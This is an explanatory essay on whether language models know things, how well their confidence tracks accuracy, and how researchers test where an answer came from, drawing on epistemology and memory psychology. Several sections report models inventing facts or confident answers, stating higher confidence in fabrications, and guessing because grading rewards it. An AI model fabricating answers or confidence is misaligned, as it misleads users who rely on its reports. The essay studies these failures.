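# Knowledge, Apparent Knowledge and Provenance in Language Models

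## What does it mean to know where a belief came from?

Provenance is the origin of a belief or an answer: the text, speaker, observation or inference it came from. It poses a particular problem for large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A model can state a claim with the same fluency whether the claim appeared in thousands of reliable texts it was trained on, appeared in the text it was just given, or was made up. Researchers want to know whether a model can tell these cases apart, and whether its source report, the statement it gives about where an answer came from, matches the real source. The subject draws on epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justification, and on the psychology of memory.

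Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France and it answers "Paris". It may have recalled the fact from training, which researchers call parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It may have copied the word from an encyclopedia page in the prompt, which makes it contextual knowledge. It may have repeated a claim the user made two messages earlier. It may have inferred the answer from a passage that places the French parliament in the same city as the Eiffel Tower. Or it may have guessed by naming the best-known city in France. The answer is the same in each case, but its reliability depends on its source. A misprint in the encyclopedia page would change the copied answer but not the recalled one, and guessing the best-known city would fail for Australia, where it gives Sydney instead of Canberra.

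### Belief, truth and luck

Philosophers have usually started from three conditions for knowledge. To know that Paris is the capital of France, a person must believe it, it must be true, and the person must have a justification, meaning good grounds for the belief. Justification is meant to rule out lucky guesses, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a justified belief can still be true by luck. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024), which applies epistemologists' definitions to language models, includes a standard example. John sees what he takes for a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is elsewhere in the field, out of his sight. John's belief is true and justified by what he saw, but he is right by accident.

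A model can easily end up in John's position. For example, a search tool might return a 2019 web page naming a town's mayor, who lost office in 2021 and won it back last month. If the model copies the name, its answer is true and its citation looks respectable, but the page has nothing to do with why the answer is true today. A test that scores only accuracy would still mark the answer correct.

Good grounds also do not help to justify a belief unless the belief rests on them. Epistemologists call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* uses it to separate the reasons that help to justify a belief from good reasons the person merely possesses. Philosophers have disagreed about Keith Lehrer's 1971 case of a superstitious lawyer, who believes that his client is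 innocent of a murder because the cards told him so. The lawyer then finds a complicated line of reasoning that he recognises shows the client's innocence, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to sustain his belief. Lehrer thought that the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced and held that the lawyer does not know his client is innocent if the cards alone fix the belief. The same problem arises daily with language models, when a user asks for the reasons behind an answer and the model writes a sound argument that may have had no part in producing that answer.

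What it takes for a belief to rest on a reason is itself in dispute. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists four accounts:

- On the causal account, the reason has to cause the belief. It also has to do so in the right way, since a person who is startled by a friend's arrival and spills hot tea does not believe that her leg hurts on the evidence of the friend.
- On the doxastic account, the reason has to seem to the believer to be a good one.
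- On the dispositional account, the believer would revise or drop the belief on losing the reason.
- A last account appeals to what the believer would say in defence of the belief if someone asked.

The choice of account matters for language models. If basing were only a matter of what the model would say when asked, a source report could hardly be wrong. The causal and dispositional accounts leave room for error, and they suggest removing the document to see whether the answer changes. But an answer that stays the same may still have been based on the document. Most models, for example, will answer "Paris" with or without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on basing compares such overdetermination to a table with four corner legs and a fifth in the middle, which stays up if either the four or the one are removed.

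### Five definitions of knowledge

Engineers have mostly used the word "know" more loosely than this. In a common test, a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". As Fierro and colleagues point out, a model may complete that sentence with Berlin but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. They therefore took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out how a model could meet each one. In all five, believing something means giving it high confidence relative to the alternatives, which in this example include Hamburg and Munich.

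| Definition | A model knows a proposition when | What a test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| True belief, after Crispin Sartwell | it is true, and the model believes it along with everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it | high confidence in the statement and its consequences, low confidence in anything that implies its denial |
| Justified true belief | it is true, the model believes it, and a justification is recoverable | high confidence, plus a training text that plainly states the fact or a chain of reasoning that holds up |
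| Knowledge as a basic state, after Timothy Williamson | the model's "knowledge bank" includes it | a distinct store of known propositions inside the model |
| Intellectual virtue, after Linda Zagzebski | it is true, the model believes it, and the belief arises only from aiming at the truth | that the answer came from reliable training data which the model can tell from unreliable data, or that the model really used a reliable document in the prompt |
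| Predictive accuracy, after J. L. Austin | believing it probably leads to other true and relevant beliefs | the true-belief test, limited to relevant consequences and tolerant of some failures |

Fierro and colleagues tested the definitions on the proposition that platypuses are mammals, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict one another, so the model fails the true-belief definition. It passes on predictive accuracy because the claim that mammals do not lay eggs is true of nearly all mammals. It also passes on justified true belief because, when asked to explain step by step, it listed warm blood, fur and milk, and noted egg-laying as an exception.

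The failure seems harsh. A biology teacher could say all three sentences and mean the last as a rule with exceptions, so a definition that forbids any contradiction among a believer's beliefs may deny knowledge to most people too. The pass on justification looks too generous. The model gave a correct explanation when prompted, but, as with Lehrer's lawyer, nothing established that its original answer rested on the steps in that explanation.

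Only the justification and virtue definitions can make knowledge depend on where a model's answer came from. They were also the two most popular definitions when the same researchers surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was accepted by 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists, and justified true belief by 47% and 57%. The idea of a knowledge bank was the least popular, with 84% of philosophers against it. Among philosophers, 54% said that language models don't know anything now and 11% said that they do, compared with 31% and 34% of computer scientists. In both groups, more respondents agreed that models could know things in theory. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists, and they were judging the models of 2024.

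### Must a believer have access to its grounds?

An older dispute about justification underlies these definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes internalism as the view that two thinkers who are alike internally have justification for the same beliefs. Many internalists add that the thinker must be able to find the grounds for a belief by reflection. Externalists deny that justification depends only on what is internal to the thinker. Many of them hold that it depends on how the belief connects with the world, for instance on whether a reliable process produced it, even if the believer knows nothing about that process.

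Laurence BonJour's 1980 case of Norman is the standard counterexample to externalism. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects but has no evidence that he, or anyone, has such a power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour expected readers to agree that Norman's belief is still unjustified. Amia Srinivasan has answered with a case that supports externalism. Nour leaves a dinner convinced that her host is racist, though she cannot name anything he did that showed it. He is racist, and she had picked up subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows he is racist. Chicken-sexers reliably sort male chicks from female ones without any idea how they do it, and some philosophers have concluded from this that a person can know something without being justified in believing it. On mixed views,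 justification needs both a reliable process and something internal to the believer.

A model that answers correctly but cannot report the basis for its answer is in roughly Norman's position. An externalist can credit it with knowledge if the process that produced the answer is reliable. An internalist who requires access to the grounds for a belief will say that the model has no justification, however often it is right. Other internalists hold that justification depends on the thinker's mental states, whether or not the thinker can access them. On their view, if a model has mental states at all, its grounds might lie in internal activity that a researcher can measure but the model cannot report.

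The externalist's proviso is hard to apply because reliability belongs to a process, and someone has to decide which process to assess. "Recalling facts from training" covers both capital cities, which a large model almost always gets right, and the birth dates of minor officials, which it may constantly get wrong. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. It matters for language models because they often present accurate recall and invention in the same tone. An answer with the outward marks of knowledge, such as fluency, confidence, reasons and citations, is apparent knowledge, whether or not it is also knowledge. Even if externalists are right and the model knows, a user who sees only the answer cannot tell which process produced it.

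### Do models have beliefs at all?

All of this assumes that a model believes something, and some philosophers and computer scientists doubt it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that when a person asks who first walked on the Moon, the model is really predicting which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. The same operation produces "Neil Armstrong", the return of Frodo Baggins to the Shire, and "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle". The first concerns the real world, the second a fictional one, and the third hardly concerns anything, but word prediction does not distinguish between them. Similarly, an encyclopedia contains the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but nobody who says the encyclopedia "knows" this means it literally. Shanahan applies the argument to the bare model and to simple question-answering systems built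 around it, and expressly leaves open that a richer system might deserve the word "belief". Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, complains that readers mistook the earlier paper for a reductionist manifesto. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the related argument that any implicit beliefs models have are about statistical correlations between tokens, the words and word fragments on which training operates.

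The best reply is that a training goal does not determine how a system achieves it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text. Whether a particular model does so is an empirical question, and they propose four standards for counting an internal state as belief-like. The state should be accurate, at least about things the model is in a position to get right. It should also cohere with the model's other such states and work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a quicker argument that models have beliefs, since they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind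 of belief, but this argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that models have knowledge.

Most experimenters use a less demanding standard for belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that a system has a belief to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of lying, looks for consistent answers across related questions and finds them more often in larger models.

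Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested Dennett's idea quantitatively. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They made sixteen requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer one hidden number per case, the supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Every case involved a yes-or-no unknown, which represents only a small part of what models do.

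Beliefs in this sense also shift with the conversation. In two models Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) found that conversational pressure without new evidence could make models give up basic factual commitments, though the paper does not conclude that models lack beliefs.

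Under a modest working definition that fits these results, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France to the extent that crediting it with this belief predicts its answers to differently worded and related questions in the same context. A sceptic can accept every prediction and still decline to call this a belief. The tests can go ahead either way, since the definition leaves open whether the belief amounts to knowledge and where it came from.

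### How people work out where a memory came from

In an influential 1993 account, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that people judge where a memory came from by its features, because memories are not stored with labels naming their source. These features include how much sight and sound the memory contains, what place and time come with it, and whether it bears traces of the mental effort of thinking something up. Psychologists call this process source monitoring. Most of these judgements are fast and automatic, but others are slow and deliberate, as when someone reasons that the news cannot have come from Anna because she was abroad that week.

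Remembering where something came from may mean telling one outside source from another (which friend made the rude remark?) or one inner source from another (did I say that, or only think it?). Telling what one perceived from what one generated oneself is called reality monitoring, and researchers have since tested language models on it. People judge the source of a memory by its features, so misleading features produce errors. For example, a vividly imagined scene can be mistaken for a witnessed one. In a well-known experiment by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, people read a list of non-famous names and later tended to identify some of them as famous. The names felt familiar because they had been on the list, but people attributed that familiarity to fame.

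Writers on language models often borrow the names of three human failures. In source amnesia, a person remembers a fact but forgets where it came from. In cryptomnesia, a person mistakes someone else's idea for a new one of their own, and so can plagiarise without meaning to. Confabulation is a sincere-sounding but invented account of a fact, a memory or a reason. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people's explanations of their own choices are often confabulated.

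Source amnesia is common and mostly harmless. Hardly anyone remembers how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, and it seems absurd to say that they therefore have no right to believe it. Externalists see this example as support for their view. For those who think a belief needs a present reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on basing suggests that the person may reason that the claim feels certain and that such feelings have proved reliable before. That defence requires a record of such feelings being right, and it replaces the lost source with a judgement about one's own confidence.

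### What training keeps and what it loses

Whether a model has any features by which to judge a fact's source depends on how it learned the fact. In Herrmann and Levinstein's simplified description of the main phase of training, the procedure gives the model the opening of a passage, say from Wikipedia, and the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. The procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the same opening would give the actual next word a higher probability. After an enormous number of such steps, the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A later phase tunes the model towards responses that people rate highly, and raters may like an answer without knowing where it came from.

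No step in this training procedure records the source of a text. An atlas, a novel and a forum post that all place the capital of France in Paris push the parameters in much the same direction, and other texts then adjust the same parameters again. The model is left with a tendency to continue sentences in a certain way, and a hoax copied by thousands of websites can leave as strong a tendency as a fact from thousands of independent reports. We infer from how training works that it keeps no record of origin, but some traces of origin may survive. Texts often name their sources in a heading, a byline or a phrase such as "according to the census", and a model that predicts such texts well will learn to associate certain claims with certain names. These associations reflect how people attribute a claim, which may differ from where it came from. For example, a model may link a famous saying with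 Einstein because many web pages do, even if no text by Einstein in its training data contains the saying.

When a model answers from a document in the prompt, the document's words are still present, and a mechanism called attention moves information from them to the position where the next word is due. The model's report of its source can therefore reflect how it used the document, though it may still report this badly. When a model recalls a fact from training, the text is no longer available. If asked where it learned the fact, the model has only its tendency to state the fact and whatever associations came with it, though it can still produce a plausible title.

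### Three separate questions

"Does the model know?" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the model knows the fact. Correct answers that stay consistent when the question is reworded or asks about the fact's consequences are evidence that it does. The second is whether the model knows that it knows, which researchers study with measures of confidence. The third is whether it knows where its knowledge came from. To answer that, someone has to establish the real source independently and compare it with the model's report.

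A person or model can know a fact without knowing its source, or know the source of an answer that is wrong. For example, a person can know that tigers are native to Asia, and know that she knows it, without being able to say who told her. A model that copies "Sydney" from a faulty page as the capital of Australia, and correctly reports that it took the answer from that page, knows the source but not the capital. A model can also be right that Paris is the capital of France, and justifiably confident, while inventing an account of where it learned this.

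## Can a model tell when it does not know?

A person who knows what she knows is more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones. To look for the same pattern in language models, researchers collect a confidence score with each answer. The score may be a number the model states when asked, or a probability researchers read from the model's output. A useful score should match how often the model is right and be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but a score can meet either condition without the other.

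### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

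Suppose a model answers four questions, with confidence 0.9 and 0.7 in its two right answers and 0.8 and 0.4 in its two wrong ones. The AUC is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. This is true of three of the four pairs, all except 0.7 and 0.8, so the AUC is 0.75. The model's average confidence is 0.7 but it got only half the questions right, so it is overconfident by 0.2 on average. Subtracting 0.2 from every score would close that gap but leave the AUC at 0.75, because the order of the answers would stay the same.

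Now suppose the model gives all four answers a confidence of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, since it is right half the time, but its scores don't help identify the wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any model can reach a calibration error of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Some researchers therefore prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The varied scores in the first example have a Brier score of 0.225 and the constant ones 0.25, so the benefit of the first model's ranking outweighs the penalty for its overconfidence.

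*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 296 of 554 placements right in a task that involved images. The model's own probabilities averaged 0.973, which made it overconfident by 0.438. Rescaling the probabilities brought the average overconfidence down to almost exactly zero, but did not make them better at separating correct placements from incorrect ones. The AUC, which measures that separation, went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference within the range of chance.

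Even a score that does both jobs is useful only if the user sees it. In the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on fifty trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, but words every reply as "The answer is X". The model's reported confidence matches its accuracy, but a user who reads only the replies will trust all fifty equally.

### Asking a model about its own answers

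Much of the later research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. It found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions if the options were lettered and the model saw them all before choosing. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and the largest model chose that option too rarely even after seeing examples.

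The researchers then turned to open questions. The model answered a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" They showed it the question again with its answer and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gave to "(A)". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, mainly with short answers.

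P(True) is a score for a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a score for the question alone. They called it P(IK), for "I know", and defined it as the probability that the model would answer correctly if it tried. They had to train the model to produce it. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were correct as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two-thirds. They added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole system to predict the target from the question.

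On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.864. The researchers then tested it on other kinds of tasks and compared it with a version trained on all the tasks except school mathematics.

| Task | AUC, trained on trivia only | AUC, trained on all but school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
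| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Transfer from trivia was weak except on arithmetic, and calibration on the new tasks was often poor. On story completion, for example, the model gave low scores to nearly everything. The arithmetic results show why both measures matter. The version trained only on trivia generally gave higher probabilities to the problems it was more likely to get right, but the probabilities themselves were badly off. Its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for the version with wider training.

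P(IK) also responded to documents, though nobody had trained it to. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. When the researchers placed an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%. A good confidence score should rise in this case, but this means that a high score indicates only that an answer is available, not whether it comes from the model's memory or from the page.

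It is also unclear how much of P(IK) is self-knowledge, because a model could predict its own failures by recognising questions that are hard for models in general. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size and design on different texts and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's averaged 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on model A's. Each model's average was only about six percentage points higher on its own questions, which suggests that much of the score reflects general difficulty.

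### Knowing how much one knows

A model might judge well whether it can answer a single question and still be unable to judge how much it knows about a subject. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested this with invented diaries. Each diarist had between one and eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document with a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1" and a few details such as the time of day. The researchers trained small models, none larger than about 3 billion parameters, on all of the entries. For 90% of the diarists, they also trained the models to answer requests to recall everything that person had written. They then made the same request about the remaining 10%. A reply counted as correct only if it contained every entry, without errors, and no invented ones.

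Small models tended to stop after a seemingly random number of entries, so they left some out or made some up. Larger models learned to stop in the right place. With 32,000 diarists in the training data, an OPT model from Meta with only 125 million parameters replied perfectly 92% of the time. Google's Flan-T5 models had to be several times larger before they improved at all. When the researchers merged each person's entries into a single document, every model did much better and the Flan-T5 models were nearly perfect. The difficulty was therefore in collecting facts spread over several documents, which is how most facts about a person appear in a real model's training data.

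Prato and colleagues conclude that these models, if large enough, know how much they know about a diarist. But the entries were numbered, so a model could also have recalled them in order and stopped when it had none left, without knowing the total. In a follow-up test, the researchers began the reply with the second entry, and the models continued with the third and fourth. Knowing when to stop is still useful self-knowledge, because a model that lacks it will invent a sixth entry for someone who wrote five. However, text about real people rarely comes in numbered entries, and the researchers had to train these models on the diaries so many times that they overfitted to the task.

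### When invented answers get the most confidence

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report a result that appears to contradict Kadavath's. They asked four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) "How confident are you in this answer?" The models tended to state higher confidence in answers they had made up than in answers they had got right. The AUC was between 0.28 and 0.36, depending on the model, where 0.5 would mean that stated confidence carried no information. At 0.28, the made-up answer gets the higher confidence score in roughly 72% of pairs of one made-up and one correct answer. A result this far below 0.5 must have a systematic cause, and the choice of questions is the obvious candidate.

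The paper's main test set has 200 questions, half of which have answers. Eighty of these cover ordinary facts and twenty cover facts that sound unlikely, such as that wombat droppings are cube-shaped. The other hundred have no answer, because they ask about fictional people and papers, historical events that never happened, citations that do not exist, and future or private matters. Kadavath and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to questions that all had answers. Mason and Anand compared right answers to real questions with made-up answers to questions that often rested on a false premise. A model might rank its answers well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

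Refusals complicate matters further. A model asked about a treaty that never existed may correctly reply, with high confidence, that there was no such treaty. If the scoring counts every reply to an unanswerable question as a fabrication, such replies will push the AUC below 0.5. The main test must have produced many refusals, because the models gave an acceptable response, counting proper refusals, 75.8% of the time. Only half of the questions had answers, so the models must have declined more than half of the unanswerable ones. Mason and Anand describe their confidence result as a comparison with fabrications, so they may have left refusals out, but they do not say. They also give only one line of the prompt, no confidence scale and no breakdown of the result by model.

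Other recent studies found stated confidence to be weak but not inverted, and the claim that it is generally inverted rests on one experiment described in little detail. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.60 across four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. It still helped to predict when the models would decline to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that, averaged over five models, confidence expressed in words separated right from wrong answers less well than either the probabilities of the words in the answer or how far repeated answers to the same question differed in meaning. These results suggest that a model's stated confidence is a poorer guide than what researchers can measure.

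Mason and Anand also offer a proof that a model cannot always be honest about what it does not know. They use the example "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it does not. But the model receives the same question in both cases, so its probability of answering is the same. It cannot answer more than half the time when the study exists and decline more than half the time when it does not, because the two probabilities would add up to more than one. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the model is the same whether or not the study exists. If Dr. Yamamoto had published a well-known study, the model's training data would probably have included it, and its parameters would be different. The proof applies best to facts that left no trace in the training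 data, such as events that happened after training.

### A familiar name

There is good evidence that whether a model answers a question or declines depends partly on whether it recognises the name in it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many separate patterns. Some of these patterns indicated whether the model recognised a particular athlete or film, for example. By strengthening them artificially, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it did not know when it would otherwise have refused. They had found the patterns in the base model, before chat training, yet the same patterns controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training seems to have adapted an existing mechanism to control refusals.

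Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) summarises the finding as showing that patterns for known names suppress refusals. According to Kazei, Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), then traced the steps that follow.

This suggests how familiarity can pass for knowledge. Suppose a model was trained on hundreds of articles about a politician, none of which mentioned where she was born. If a user asks for her birthplace, the model recognises her name, and that recognition suppresses the refusal, so it gives a plausible city. If it had not recognised the name, it might have said that it didn't know. The people in Jacoby's experiment made a similar mistake with the non-famous names. In both cases the recognition is accurate, but it applies to the name and not to the fact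 in question.

Kazei's own results fit this account. He gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 questions, including 153 on obscure facts that had probably appeared in its training data. One asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. The answer is Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named someone else. It got about two-thirds of these obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The model had apparently learned to decline questions about recent years, which is a much cruder rule than declining when it does not know the answer. The same model graded the answers, but another model agreed with its grades on all 30 answers in a sample.

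Kazei also looked at the model's internal activity just before it wrote the first word. This activity predicted whether the model would refuse or confabulate better than the text of the question did, by 7 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage on the same questions was too small to be sure of. Predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct was harder, and its internal activity added 3 points or less. When Kazei pushed the activity towards refusal, most of Qwen's confabulations opened as refusals, but only about a third of them stayed refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Making the model start with the opening words of a refusal worked equally well. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into confabulations and left correct answers alone. In this model at least, the mechanism seems to govern whether the reply begins as an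 answer or a refusal, and has little to do with whether the model has the fact.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because training and testing reward guessing, and they compare models to students facing a hard exam. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If the test took away a point for each wrong answer, the expected score for the same guess would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Developers who choose between models by their accuracy on tests that don't penalize wrong answers will tend to choose the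 ones that guess.

Grading explains why confident errors persist, but some would occur without it. Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors start earlier, because a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will produce some false ones. For example, nothing about the date 4 March marks it as a particular minor official's birthday. A model that has learned what birthdays look like, but not this one, can produce many equally plausible dates, almost all of them wrong.

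DeVilling blames a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He argues that raters favour fluent and complete answers over admissions of uncertainty. In an exchange he quotes, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock, it apologised and agreed. The example is revealing, but the essay does not measure how much of this behaviour comes from preference training. Kadavath and colleagues found that this kind of training made one of their models look badly calibrated. They could largely correct this by spreading the model's probabilities more evenly, and the same adjustment worked on three different tests. The training had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information behind it.

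If rewards can teach a model to guess, they should also be able to teach it to stop guessing. Meta's developers trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly. The published reports on the Qwen and Gemma models that Kazei tested describe no such step. He found that Llama's internal activity was much better than Qwen's at predicting which of the model's own answers to standard trivia questions would be correct. This fits the idea, but the three models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

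### Current frontier models

Most of the experiments above used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the argument from incentives, said that GPT-5 still hallucinated, though significantly less. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random guesser despite reasonable accuracy. Larger models and those given more reasoning effort were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always. Two models beat the human tester, but a single tester is a weak basis for comparison.

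Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave each one a probability of success and then attempted the 87 that survived an audit. The probabilities predicted its successes with an AUC of 0.714, which is respectable because the model had already discarded the problems it gave little chance of solving, and those are usually the easiest to rank. No human had solved any of these problems, so the model could not have ranked them by remembering which ones people had solved.

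A model's stated confidence can also be more informative after it answers than before. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the two. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had an AUC of 0.500 before answering, no better than guessing, and 0.791 afterwards. The improvement was modest for factual recall. This is probably because a mathematical solution contains steps and a result that the model can check, while a recalled name or date usually comes with no working, so writing it down gives the model little new evidence.

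## How can a test establish where an answer came from?

A researcher can check a model's confidence using only the right answers, but checking its report of where an answer came from also requires knowing the actual source. The answer itself doesn't show this, and asking the model doesn't help, because its report is what the test is meant to check. The researcher has to build the test so that the source is known, or find a way to measure it.

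### Documents that contradict memory

The simplest way is to create a knowledge conflict. Researchers first ask a question without any document to find out what the model recalls, then ask it again with a document that gives a different answer. If the document says that the capital of Australia is Melbourne, an answer of "Melbourne" came from the document, "Canberra" from memory, and "Perth" from neither.

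*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to the passage's answer and to the alternative on two collections of such questions, NQ-Swap and ConflictQA. Qwen3-8B assigned the passage's answer the higher probability on 88% of the NQ-Swap questions and 98% of the ConflictQA questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 83% and 96%.

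The researchers then scrambled a small part of the models' internal activity in four neighbouring layers, the successive stages through which a model processes text. This part has almost no direct effect on which word comes next. On NQ-Swap, Qwen's preference for the passage fell from 88% to 22%, but its accuracy on factual questions without a passage fell by no more than two percentage points. When they scrambled a different part, chosen to do the same general damage, the preference for the passage fell only to 81%, while factual accuracy fell by 14 to 17 points. The first intervention had a weaker effect on Llama, whose preference for the passage fell from 83% to 65%. At least in Qwen, then, reading and recalling seem to depend on partly separate processes, so a model's report of which one produced its answer can be accurate or inaccurate.

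The same experiment also shows that a model that stops using its document doesn't necessarily answer from memory. After the scrambling, the remembered answer became more probable, but a plausible wrong answer found in neither the document nor memory rose by almost the same amount. Evidence that a model ignored its document therefore doesn't show that its answer came from memory.

Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) object in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that conflict tests do not separate the source of an answer from how a model resolves a contradiction. Most pages that a search tool finds about Australia will agree with the model about the country's capital. How a model behaves when a page contradicts it may be a poor guide to how it behaves when a page agrees with it.

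### Facts that only one source could supply

Researchers can avoid the contradiction by making sure that only one source contains the fact, most reliably by inventing it. Suppose a researcher makes up a museum that opened in 1887. If the year appears only in the prompt, a model that states it must have read it there, barring a lucky guess. If the researcher instead trains the model on documents about the museum, a model that later states the year without a document in the prompt must have recalled it. Prato and colleagues used this second method with invented diaries. The same reasoning applies to a prefill, which is text that a researcher writes into the model's own reply, because the researcher knows who wrote it.

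An invented fact also has to be hard to guess. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) had models make choices on behalf of fictitious characters, such as picking a hotel for Prometheus, and then asked them how heavily they had weighted the noise level, the room size and three other features. Before any training on the characters' tastes, all but the smallest model described their own choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. A model can pick the quiet hotel and say that it values quiet without any information about how it made the choice. The researchers therefore drew the tastes at random, so that Prometheus might like noisy hotels far from the centre.

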